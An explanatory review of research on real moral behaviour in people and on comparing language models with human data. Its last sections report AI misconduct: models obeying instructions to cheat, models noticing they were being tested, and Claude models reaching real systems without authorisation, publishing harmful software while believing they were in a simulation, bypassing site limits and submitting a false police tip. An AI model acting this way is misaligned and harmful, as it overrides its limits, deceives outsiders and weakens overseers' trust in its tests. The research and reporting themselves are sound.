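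Most virtual reality experiments on moral choices have been only partly realistic. Slater's participants were upset enough to hesitate and repeat questions, but they knew nobody was being hurt, and they could leave. The simulation was realistic enough to study stress and concern for a victim, but probably not to estimate how many people would obey or kill in real life. A more convincing simulation might improve such estimates, but it would also bring back the distress that researchers hoped to avoid.

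Ramirez and LaBarge also worry that participants in the footbridge dilemma learn to see another person's body as a tool. A single session seems unlikely to change anyone's character, but repeated sessions might have some effect. Pucci and Gagliardi recommend following participants over time to see whether repeated exposure changes their moral sensitivity or emotional control.

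## Observing moral behaviour outside the laboratory

Researchers can study moral behaviour in events they did not arrange, such as lost wallets, street fights and kidney donations to strangers. This lets them observe bigger sacrifices and more serious harm than an ethics board would let them create, and they don't have to convince anyone that the stakes are real.

Researchers give up control when they observe moral behaviour outside the laboratory. Suppose a researcher watches films of street fights and finds that bystanders step in more often on busy streets. Nobody randomly assigned the fights to streets, so the busy streets may also have had more sober crowds or milder fights. The films don't show whether a man who stepped in wanted to protect the victim or impress his friends. Nobody asked him beforehand what he would do, so the researcher can't check whether his response to a vignette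 would have predicted what he did. Researchers have found ways around each of these problems, but rarely around all of them in one study.

### Reports from daily life

One approach is to ask people about moral and immoral acts soon after they encounter them. For *Morality in everyday life*, Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signalled their smartphones five times a day for three days. After each signal, participants said whether in the past hour they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act, and described it in their own words. Of the 13,240 reports they sent, 28.9% mentioned such an act, or about three acts per person over the three days.

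The descriptions give some idea of what vignettes would need to cover to resemble ordinary life. About half the acts (50.6%) concerned care or harm, 13.9% concerned fairness and 12.8% honesty. Hofmann and colleagues sorted the acts by moral theme but did not record whether someone had traded another person's welfare against their own gain, or harmed one person to help several, so their figures can't show how common trolley-like choices are.

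Asking about the past hour reduces forgetting, but the answers are still self-reports. Participants were about three times as likely to report doing something moral as something immoral, according to *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014). They heard about other people's immoral acts more than twice as often as their moral ones. The psychologist Jesse Graham, quoted in Pacific Standard, said that moral life consists largely of noting one's own good deeds and gossiping about other people's bad ones. Bad deeds may make better gossip, but participants probably also overlooked or hid some of their own.

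Hofmann and colleagues relied on self-reports, which makes one of their results harder to interpret. People who reported a good deed were more likely than average to report a bad one later that day, and less likely to report another good one. Hofmann and colleagues see this as moral licensing, in which doing good makes people relax their standards. However, someone who has told researchers about a good deed may also feel freer to admit a bad one. That would explain why people reported more bad deeds, but not why they reported fewer good ones.

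### Seventeen thousand lost wallets

Field experiments keep random assignment by staging a small event in an ordinary place. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, theatres, post offices, hotels, police stations and similar places in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant claimed to have found the wallet round the corner, asked an employee at the counter to take care of it, and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with an invented owner's name and email address. Some wallets, chosen at random, also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

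Employees emailed the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. Employees reported wallets with money at a higher rate in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team also tried wallets with $94.15, and employees reported an even larger share of these.

Cohn and colleagues looked for the employees' motives by varying what was in the wallet, rather than by asking for their reasons. Some wallets held a key, which is valuable only to the owner. Employees reported these wallets 9.2 percentage points more often than wallets with the same money but no key, which suggests that some of them cared about the owner. The effect of money was much the same whether or not there were security cameras or other people present, so fear of getting caught is a less likely explanation for it. When the researchers collected some of the reported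 wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there, so employees were not emailing the owner and keeping the cash.

The researchers then asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the results for the United States. The actual rates below combine the three countries where all three amounts were tested, so their trends are easier to compare with the predictions than their exact levels.

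| Money in the wallet | Employees who emailed the owner | Public's prediction | Economists' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

Most of the public (64%) expected honesty to fall as the money increased, and only 18% expected it to rise. Economists did somewhat better, but 49% of them also expected a fall. In Amsterdam, students had expected their fellow students to defy the unethical researcher far more often than those students actually did. People can therefore be too cynical or too trusting about strangers, so a general correction for optimism would not fix their forecasts.

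Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Caring and sharing*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, that people are far too pessimistic about whether lost wallets will be returned. They report that the actual return rate across the 40 countries was 1.8 times what people expected. But the survey respondents were asked about a stranger finding a wallet, while Cohn's assistants handed wallets to employees at a reception desk, who may feel that lost property is part of their job. Toronto offers a closer comparison, because the experimenters there dropped the wallets. Residents expected 23% to be returned, and over 80% were.

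The average expectation was badly wrong, but expectations were still informative about how countries ranked. Across countries, the correlation between the return rate people expected from strangers and the actual rate was 0.62. The pattern is similar to the invented example in which everyone paid £8 less than they promised.

The University of Michigan reports that the researchers also described the field experiment's situation in a vignette to more than 2,500 people in the same three countries and asked how they would respond. These people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, which fits what the employees did. People who imagined holding the wallet themselves recognised a motive that people predicting others' behaviour had mostly ignored. But the survey does not test how well individuals predict their own behaviour, because rating how theft would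 feel is different from forecasting what one would do, and the people who read the vignette had not received a wallet.

An email is also an imperfect measure of honesty. In China, employees emailed the owners of only 7% of the wallets without money. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, point out that ordinary people there seldom use email. The researchers put a code for the messaging app WeChat on about 660 wallets in Beijing and Shanghai, and finders reported 59.3% of them. They warn against comparing the two rates directly because the experiments differed in other ways. Still, such a large gap suggests that some of the apparent differences in honesty between countries are differences in how people communicate.

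In another replication in China, researchers also counted wallets that employees had kept safe without emailing anyone, and linked this behaviour to collectivism. Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, three members of the original team, traced that link to an error in the statistical analysis. Their correction undermines the cultural explanation, but employees can still keep a stranger's wallet safe without sending an email.

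### Bystanders on camera

To study real violence, researchers depend on events they had no part in. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. Camera operators were told to record every conflict they noticed, from heated arguments to serious violence. Of 1,225 clips, 219 met the researchers' requirements, such as good picture quality and no police present at the start. Trained coders then counted how many bystanders tried to calm or separate the people in conflict, or helped or consoled a victim.

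At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them intervened. The rate of intervention did not differ significantly between the three countries. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by about 10%.

This is consistent with the bystander effect that Grzyb found among train passengers, because each person can be less likely to help in a crowd while the victim is more likely to get help from someone. Suppose a lone passer-by helps 60% of the time and each member of a crowd of 16 helps 14% of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of the 16 helps is 1 − 0.86¹⁶, or about 91%. Philpot and colleagues measured whether anyone helped, so their result is compatible with a strong bystander effect, a weak one or none.

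The researchers' definitions also affect the 90.9%. A calming hand gesture counted as intervening, and everyone except the two people who started the conflict counted as a bystander, including friends who had come with them. People may be much quicker to restrain a friend than to protect a stranger. On the other hand, the footage had no sound, so the coders missed anyone who only shouted at the pair to stop. Most of the cameras covered nightlife and business districts, and the clips included many situations less dangerous than a beating. Lindegaard, one of the researchers, lists follow-up studies of the same kind, including one that found that bystanders who intervened had a low risk of getting hurt.

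Older methods produced very different estimates of how often bystanders intervene. Philpot and colleagues cite one study of official case files in which bystanders tried to mediate in 10.8% of incidents, and another in which they intervened in 73.8%. Observers in bars recorded calming interventions in 26.2% to 39.5% of assaults. The incidents differed too, but written records probably leave out a lot of what cameras record, and observers in a crowded room probably miss a lot of it as well.

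Nobody knows what the people in the footage would have said they would do. Researchers could partly address this by describing each clip in writing, up to the moment the conflict began, and asking other people whether they would step in. Comparing their answers with the footage would show any average difference between imagined and real intervention, but not whether individuals' answers predicted their behaviour.

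### People who have given a kidney to a stranger

Researchers can also start with people known to have made a moral choice that required sacrifice and ask how their moral views differ from other people's. In *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022) compared the moral views of 61 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with those of 58 people of similar age, sex, race and education. The researchers point out that no experimenter could ethically persuade volunteers to make a sacrifice like this.

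Amormino and colleagues used questionnaires about general principles instead of vignettes. One was the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which separately measures impartial beneficence (concern for everyone's welfare, even at a cost to oneself) and instrumental harm (willingness to harm some people for the greater good). Donors averaged 4.60 on impartial beneficence on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.98 for the comparison group. The difference remained when the researchers left out a statement that people should feel obliged to give away a kidney. They found no significant difference on instrumental harm.

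A sacrificial dilemma would therefore probably fail to identify the donors. They resemble other people in their acceptance of instrumental harm, the part of utilitarian thinking that trolley problems mostly measure, but differ in their impartial concern. In the 45-country study by Bago and colleagues, approval of the sacrifice was moderately related to accepting instrumental harm but only weakly related to impartial concern.

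*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) replicated the result for impartial beneficence. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues compared 65 organ donors and 119 effective altruists (people committed to doing as much good as they can with their money and time) with 176 other adults. Both groups scored higher than the other adults on impartial beneficence, but only the effective altruists were also more accepting of instrumental harm. Amormino's donors had also been more concerned about harm and care on a second questionnaire, but Law's donors were not.

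Both teams questioned people after they had donated, so giving a kidney might have changed how they think about strangers. Amormino and colleagues consider this less likely because donors also perform an unusual number of other altruistic acts over their lives. Even if the views came first, a questionnaire would be almost useless for predicting who will donate. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* reports about 4,000 such donors in the United States between 2001 and 2022, or roughly one for every 65,000 adults. In Amormino's data, each extra point of impartial beneficence multiplied the odds of being a donor by 1.65. If that ratio holds in the whole population, someone who scores one point above average has about a one in 39,000 chance of being a donor.

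### Dilemma answers in the pandemic

Studies of donors start with people who have already acted, but the COVID-19 pandemic let some researchers collect answers to dilemmas first and ask about behaviour later. In August 2019, Francis, who had led the virtual footbridge experiments, and McNabb gave 107 people 14 sacrificial dilemmas and the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. *Moral decision-making during COVID-19* (Francis and McNabb, 2022) reports that 83 of them answered again in April 2020 and said how often they followed 11 recommended behaviours, such as keeping their distance from others. In the autumn, 73 did so again.

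Neither the dilemmas nor the scale significantly predicted how closely people said they had followed the advice. Answers to the trolley dilemmas barely changed, with 65% utilitarian before the pandemic, 64% in April and 68% in the autumn, so people's views seem to have been fairly stable.

But the sample was small. The p-value of .575 for the April dilemmas implies a correlation of about 0.06, positive or negative, and the true figure could be as large as 0.28. The result rules out a strong link but not one as modest as Bostyn's group found with real shocks.

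There is also little reason to expect a link, because staying at home doesn't require anyone to choose between utilitarian and deontological principles. A person might do it to save lives, to obey the law or to avoid getting ill. Francis and McNabb acknowledge this and suggest that future research use behaviour with a clearer trade-off. They note, for example, that someone who accepts instrumental harm might favour lifting restrictions to benefit the young even if more old people died. They also cite research by Kneer and Hannikainen on opinions about triage, which means deciding which patients to treat first when resources are short. People leaned towards utilitarian choices during the pandemic, but again this was unrelated to their decisions before it.

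Participants' views on whether it was morally wrong to break the new rules predicted their reported behaviour better. Those who thought it was wrong said they followed the advice more closely, with correlations of 0.31 in April and 0.40 in the autumn. This supports the complaint by Colman and colleagues that the mouse study used views about one kind of act to predict another. But participants gave both answers in the same session, which weakens the evidence, because someone who has just condemned house parties may not want to admit to holding one. Francis and McNabb cite a survey experiment suggesting that the public did not hide its rule-breaking, but nobody checked what their own participants had done.

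### People who never agreed to take part

In field studies, the person making the choice often hasn't consented, whereas in experiments that inflict real pain, the main difficulty over consent concerns the victim. The employees who accepted the wallets didn't know they were in an experiment, and asking their permission would have ruined it, because few people would keep a wallet if they knew a researcher was watching.

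A wallet experiment has a good case for a waiver of consent under the Common Rule, because it takes a few minutes of an employee's time and the researchers don't need to know anyone's name.

The lie is harder to justify. *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, by Charness and colleagues, covers many borderline practices in laboratory and field experiments but treats explicitly false information as a clear case of deception. By that standard, an assistant who claims to have found a wallet that his employer gave him is clearly deceiving people, although two of Cohn's co-authors worked in an economics department. Economists object to deception mainly because they want to protect volunteers' trust in laboratories, and people who never learn that they took part can't lose that trust. But if news of such experiments made people suspicious of lost property, it would harm people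 who had really lost their wallets. In online experiments in China, Hung and colleagues found that people who suspected a scam were less willing to report a wallet, and that a message assuring them it was safe made them even less willing.

Debriefing, the usual remedy for deception, is also difficult. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* describes this problem in online studies, where participants can close the browser before reaching the explanation. In the wallet experiment, researchers could easily debrief employees who emailed the owner. To reach the others, they would have to return to the counter, where colleagues or a manager might find out that an employee had kept a wallet. Debriefing those employees could therefore harm them more than the deception did.

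Philpot's team did not deceive anyone or cause any of the fights, so the main risk was to privacy. The authorities that supplied the footage required the researchers to store it securely, protect the identities of the people in it and keep it from the public. The people filmed had not agreed to be studied, but limiting the study to those who agreed afterwards would probably have excluded many of the worst aggressors. Even the phone survey collected information about people who had not consented, because some participants described a friend's lie.

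### Acts that researchers almost never see

None of these methods captures someone deciding to kill one innocent person to save five. People who deliberately cause serious harm usually try to avoid witnesses, and they have good reasons to lie afterwards. Police and court files cover only acts that came to light, and the people who compile the files are trying to establish guilt. The gap between 10.8% and 73.8% in the bystander studies suggests that even acts committed in public can be hard to count from files.

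Triage is closer to a trolley problem and is better documented. A hospital can often establish which of two patients received the last ventilator and what happened to the other. The reason for the choice is harder to establish, because the patients may have had different chances of survival, and the doctor may have followed a protocol that she disagreed with. Researchers could show doctors anonymous versions of past cases from their own hospital, ask what they would do, and compare their answers with the recorded decisions. If the doctors did not recognise the cases, this would provide the matching hypothetical measure that most field research lacks.

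Records of killing in war may include orders, ammunition used and deaths, but they may not show intent. A soldier who deliberately misses can leave the same record as one with poor aim. An interviewer can ask him whether he meant to miss, but he may be answering years later and may want to protect comrades or avoid prosecution. Interviews are therefore more useful for learning people's reasons than for estimating how many killed or refused to.

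Researchers can also recruit people known to have killed, much as Amormino's team recruited people known to have donated a kidney. Seyll and colleagues recruited former perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. But many of these participants said they resisted immoral orders because of their own past, so their behaviour in the experiment is a poor guide to what they would have done before the genocide.

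## Comparing AI systems with human data

The shortage of evidence about what people do when someone can be hurt also limits research on AI. A language model is an AI system that produces text, and can act through tools, by continuing the text it is given. To tell whether one makes moral choices as people do, researchers need a human baseline, meaning data on how people choose in the same task. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, argue that such data are scarce for choices with real consequences, which makes it hard to tell whether a model's moral answers come from anything like human moral thinking. They attribute the scarcity to ethical constraints, citing O'Connor and colleagues, who mentioned ethics only in passing. They also overstate the scarcity a little, since other experiments with real shocks or money could have served as baselines. But such data are certainly much scarcer than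 answers to vignettes.

### Pain versus Gain as text

Zhang and colleagues rewrote Pain versus Gain, the experiment in which volunteers could spend up to £20 to spare a stranger 20 shocks, as a text that language models could answer. Two psychology experts filled in details that the original paper had left out, such as what the room looked like and how the sample shock felt. Its five formats follow the five versions of the original experiment. In the last, which Zhang and colleagues call "Real", the model read one of 11 descriptions of the Receiver's hand after each choice, one for each shock level from 0 to 10.

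Nobody received a shock and no money changed hands in any format. The money a model "kept" was the part of an imaginary £20 left over when its answers were added up. The table gives the average for 11 models beside the human results.

| Format | Kept by models | Kept by people in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | £0.36 | £1.53 |
| Longer description | £0.55 | Significantly more than with the short description |
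| Trial by trial | £7.28 | Significantly more than with the longer description |
| Near-real | £7.31 | Significantly more than trial by trial |
| Real (for models, described pain) | £4.86 | £12.52, not significantly different from near-real |

The averages and standard deviations fit exactly if each model answered ten times and, for both descriptions, gave away either all the money or none of it each time. In that case, the models gave away the whole £20 in 108 of the 110 answers to the short description. The people who read the original short description probably made the same all-or-nothing choice.

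The text version also repeated a flaw in the original. The two descriptions ended with "What would you choose to do?", while the other formats prompted the model for the amount it chose to spend on each trial. The jump from £0.55 to £7.28 may come from repeating the decision, from asking for an amount, or both. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, kept exactly £10 in every trial-by-trial and near-real run, which is the amount left after spending 50p on each trial. That looks more like a tendency to pick the middle of a scale than a judgement about how much a stranger's pain matters.

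The models also varied enormously around the average. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen-Max kept nothing in any format, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, kept £14.49 even when it read about the pain. Most of the 11 models date from 2023 or 2024, so they were several generations old when the paper appeared, and the results are weak evidence about the models people use now.

### What the people actually did

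In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues wrongly say that people kept significantly less money when feedback about another person's pain was real than when it was hypothetical. FeldmanHall and colleagues found that people kept about eight times as much in the real version as in the short written one. The claim is also wrong if "hypothetical" means the near-real version, because the amounts kept in that version and the real one did not differ significantly.

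Because of this error, anyone who relied on the introduction would think the models had responded as people do. The models kept less after reading about the Receiver's pain, £4.86 compared with £7.31 in the near-real format.

In the results section, Zhang and colleagues correctly report that people kept more as the versions became more concrete, and that this differs from the pattern in the models. They then suggest, however, that the human pattern may reflect "increasing salience of the duty not to harm". If that duty had become more salient, people should have spent more to protect the Receiver, but they spent less. FeldmanHall and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that the duty dominates when people read a bare description and has less influence as the situation becomes more detailed. Zhang and colleagues' explanation would fit the models better than it fits people.

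The human data also can't show how seeing someone's pain affects a decision, because the real version added the film of the Receiver's hand and the real money together. The film could have made people more generous while the money made them less so. The groups were small, so the data don't rule out that people keep about £2.50 less in the real version than in the near-real one, which is roughly what the models did.

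People and models differ more clearly one step earlier. People kept more when they had met the Receiver and felt a sample shock, but adding a description of both made almost no difference to the models. If people changed their minds because the shock hurt less than they had feared, reading about a mild shock would be a poor substitute for feeling one.

The baseline for the real version comes from 20 volunteers, who kept £12.52 on average with a standard deviation of £4.80. Dividing £4.80 by the square root of 20 gives a standard error of £1.07. The 95% interval for a sample of this size is the average plus or minus 2.09 standard errors, or about £10.30 to £14.80. This interval covers only chance variation among similar people. FeldmanHall and colleagues recruited from a volunteer panel and postgraduate students in Cambridge, and the real average might be quite different in another country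 or among people who needed the money more.

Only two of the 11 models fall inside the interval, Llama 3 8B at £12.40 and Llama 3.1 8B at £14.49, and they are among the smallest and least capable. Centaur, which its developers trained on people's responses in psychology experiments to imitate human behaviour, kept £1.27, far below the interval. This suggests that matching the human average is not good evidence of human-like moral thinking. The two Llama models probably matched it by accident, which is easy to do with a single average.

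### Where human data are plentiful

Researchers who compare models with people on vignettes have far more human data. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, chose 41 trolley-type vignettes partly for this reason. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares many models with established human preferences about whom a self-driving car should spare, such as the young or the old.

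The data are plentiful but inconsistent. Engel and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models were generally much more utilitarian than people. GPT-4 remained utilitarian even when told to decide on deontological grounds, while the older GPT-3.5 often refused to decide. But Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that models tended to favour doing nothing, even when acting would have helped more people.

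In the first study described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), four models and 285 people, recruited to be representative of the United States, responded to 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. People often prefer inaction, a tendency called omission bias, but the models showed it more strongly. The bias appeared whether acting would break a moral rule or follow one, so it wasn't simply a deontological objection to doing harm. Because the utilitarian option in trolley problems normally requires action, a study of GPT that uses them can't separate omission bias from that objection.

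The models also answered "no" too often. For example, a model might answer "no" when a nurse asks whether she should report a colleague's mistake, and "no" again when she asks whether she should keep quiet about it. Cheung and colleagues found this kind of inconsistency in models but not in people. They confirmed it with 474 more participants and reworded dilemmas, and again with everyday conflicts from an online forum.

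The last study compared three versions of the Llama 3.1 model. The version trained to be a chatbot had both biases, but neither Centaur nor the version without that training did. Training a model to give answers that people like may therefore have created the biases, though a comparison within one family of models can't show that this happens generally.

On the problems about self-interest, the models gave more altruistic answers than people did, but the people were only saying what they would do. In Pain versus Gain, people acted far less generously than the short description suggested, so the gap between the models' answers and human behaviour might be larger. It could also be smaller, because people sometimes behave better than they predict, as the students in Toronto did when they had a chance to cheat. We can't tell which from stated choices alone, however many people are included.

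### Small changes in wording

A model's answer to a vignette can also depend on details that should make no difference. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people do not hold.

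Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, looked for the opposite fault by making small changes in wording that should matter a great deal. They took 30 short descriptions of behaviour from earlier research, on which GPT-3.5's ratings had closely matched people's, and altered a few words in each. In one, a man who cut off a village elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the altered set from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both sets.

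Each model's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the average human ratings on the original descriptions, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered ones.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
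| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |

On average, the changes moved people's ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Centaur came closer to people, with an average shift of 1.25, but so did the ordinary Llama model it was built from, at 1.18. Training Centaur on about ten million responses from 160 experiments seems to have made little difference here.

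Some of the altered descriptions are bizarre, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. A model might treat an odd word as a typing error and rate a more likely sentence instead, although Schröder and colleagues told both people and models that surprising words were not mistakes. That explanation fits the prisoner example less well, because the altered sentence makes sense. The models were also small or old, and better ones may well respond more accurately to changes in wording.

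The study gives reason for caution when a model matches human answers on a familiar vignette. Models learn from published text, which may include the vignettes, the human results and discussions of both. A model could therefore reproduce the average human answer without responding to the features that led people to give it. The same risk applies to Pain versus Gain, which has been in print since 2012. Researchers could reduce this risk by changing the amounts, the type of harm and the story, then collecting human data on the new version.

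### Cheating for real money

Some researchers have compared models with people who had money at stake. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a task in which someone sees ten die rolls and reports them, earning one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report would earn 35 cents and a report of ten sixes would earn 60.

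For the comparison with models, 390 people wrote instructions telling someone else how to report the rolls. Another 975 people received these instructions and earned more if they followed them. GPT-4 also received the instructions, and Köbis and colleagues later tested three more models. Both people and models nearly always obeyed requests to be honest. When instructed to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time, while many people reported honestly.

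Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where people earned money and then declared their earnings, which were taxed at 35%. The tax went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 60 to 95%.

The comparison by Köbis and colleagues is much better than the one with Pain versus Gain. People and models worked from the same written instructions, the human samples were large, and nobody was deceived about the money. Köbis and colleagues also gave each type of agent the instructions meant for the other, in case people had written differently to machines, and the models still complied more than people did.

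People lost pay by refusing, while the models had no pay to lose. This difference should have made people more likely to comply than the models, so it can't explain why people complied less. A better explanation is that developers train models to do what users ask. The experiment measures obedience more than temptation, so it addresses Milgram's question more than FeldmanHall's.

It also shows that there is no single human rate of dishonesty to compare a model with. When people reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. When they set a goal for a simple machine on a dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. A developer who wanted to claim that a model was "as honest as people" could get very different results depending on which situation they chose.

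Warnings reduced the models' cheating, but the wording and position of the warning mattered. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still complied with most requests after a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness. The most effective warning was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions forbidding the models to misreport the rolls. All four models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to what newer ones would do. The rates do justify repeating the experiment, which would be cheap because the human data already exist.

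### What a fair comparison needs

The table sets out five conditions for a like-for-like comparison and how far the two experiments meet them.

| Condition | What it requires | Pain versus Gain as text | Delegated cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The same choice for people and models | Text replaced the meeting, the sample shock and the film | Met |
| Format | The same questions, scales and number of decisions | People marked a scale and models typed an amount | Largely met, with the same written instructions |
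| Stakes | The same things depend on the choice | People could win up to £200; nothing depended on the models' answers | People lost pay by refusing; models lost nothing |
| Beliefs | People and models treat the situation as equally real | Doubters excluded among people; no check reported for models | No deception of people; unclear for models |
| Sampling | Enough people, and a sensible choice of models and runs | 20 people in the real version; 11 models | 975 and 869 human agents; four models |

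Testing people and AI systems in the same format is difficult. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* describes giving ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet the same questions, options and scales that people had answered in earlier research. When a model replied that an AI has no moral preferences, the researchers asked it again to choose an option, which presumably did not happen with the human participants. Identical wording can also make the comparison unfair if models tend to choose options with a certain label. The best solution is probably to use several labels and orders with both people and models, then average the results.

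Asking one model the same question ten times is more like asking one person ten times than like asking ten people. The spread of answers shows how much that model's responses vary by chance, not how much people or models differ from one another. An average across models also depends on which ones the researchers include. Without the two small Llama models, the average amount kept in Zhang and colleagues' last format would fall from £4.86 to £2.95.

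The result of a comparison also depends on which people the model is compared with. British participants in the orphanage experiment were much more likely to click the switch than Chinese participants, so a model could match one group and not the other. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports research in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimated those of others. A developer who tested a model only against Americans would miss this difference.

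Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no matched human test, and the easiest improvement would be to give their five texts to several hundred people. That would show whether people and models respond alike to the same words, but the choices would still have no real consequences. Researchers could add these by adapting a game like Dickinson's, in which other participants' $1 bonuses lay on the tracks. People and models would read the same screens and choose under the same rules, and the researchers would pay or withhold real bonuses according to each choice. The people whose bonuses were at risk would agree to this beforehand, and nobody would have to lie to them, the human choosers or the models.

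Models have a practical advantage over people as research subjects. A person who has answered a vignette remembers it when making the real choice, and may try to be consistent. A researcher can start a model afresh each time, and so give the same model the imagined and real versions without the first affecting the second. This would make it fairly easy to measure the gap between a model's answer to the vignette and its behaviour in the real version.

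### What counts as a real consequence for a model

A model that can send emails, fill in forms or move money can make choices with real consequences, but it has no obvious equivalent of the Decider's £20. Nobody has shown that a model loses anything when it gives up money, and unless the chooser stands to lose something, Pain versus Gain doesn't set self-interest against someone else's pain.

For an AI model, the nearest equivalent to keeping money may be finishing a task. The AI company Anthropic has described how its Claude models sometimes work around a restriction when they can't complete a job, which it calls "persistence". A researcher could use this tendency by giving a model a budget that it needs for a job and letting it spend some of it to protect a volunteer from a small loss. If the model spent too much on the volunteer, the job would fail. This would recreate the conflict without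 assuming that a model wants money.

A model may also treat a real situation as a test, or a test as real. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's October 2025 report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes tests of extreme misconduct such as attempted murder. The model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Anthropic didn't publish the full results because it didn't trust them to show how the model would act in a real situation of that kind.

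The same doubt applies to research on people, including the students who faced the mice. Researchers can sometimes read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which is more direct than a questionnaire afterwards. But this reasoning may leave things out, and Anthropic suspected that Haiku 4.5 also recognised tests without mentioning it.

Anthropic reported cases of the opposite mistake, in which models treated real systems as simulated. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models in security tests gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. According to a later report quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

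The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* describes a model's reasoning in one of these tests. The model wrote that publishing harmful software on the real internet would be unacceptable, but it concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because it took the 2026 date as a sign that the environment was artificial. It then published the software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

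Milgram's participants harmed nobody, though many believed they were hurting a man. In this case the harm was real, but the model's reasoning treated it as imaginary. The model's conduct is therefore weak evidence that it would do the same if it had concluded that the victims were real, just as pressing a switch is weak evidence of cruelty in someone who is sure the shocks are fake. The conduct is strong evidence of a different danger, since a model that can convince itself that nothing is real may cause harm that it has correctly identified as wrong.

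### Outsiders who never agreed to a test

Giving models access to real websites avoids the artificiality of vignettes, but it can affect people outside the research. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes several kinds of unintended action by Claude models on real websites. The models submitted sensitive forms, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

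In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July 2026, it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the tip said that the sender remembered seeing someone matching the description near a certain street, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

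The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police in October, and the department called the delay unacceptable. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the police pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. If the tip had reached detectives, they might have wasted time on it or questioned an innocent person.

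Tests on live websites put nearly all the risk on outsiders, who may not be covered by the Common Rule. Anthropic was collecting data about its model, not about Philadelphia detectives or bereaved families. Researchers in the wallet experiment designed their brief, harmless request in advance, but nobody at Anthropic had planned the tip, so no review board could have weighed its risks beforehand. A board could still have asked why a test on random web pages allowed the model to submit forms.

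These cases are also hard to interpret as moral choices. Anthropic thinks that Haiku 4.5 was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. In another test, the same model had instructions to stop before submitting a form but submitted it several times, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased model sent a real government form when its practice copy failed to load or it accidentally closed the copy. A bad outcome may reflect a mistake about the situation more than a willingness to do harm, as with the simulator drivers who had two seconds to avoid five pedestrians.

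After these incidents, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but researchers must again rely on simulations, which models may recognise as such. Tests with small real stakes and consenting volunteers would be a reasonable compromise. They could not show how a model behaves when the stakes are high, a limitation they would share with experiments on people.

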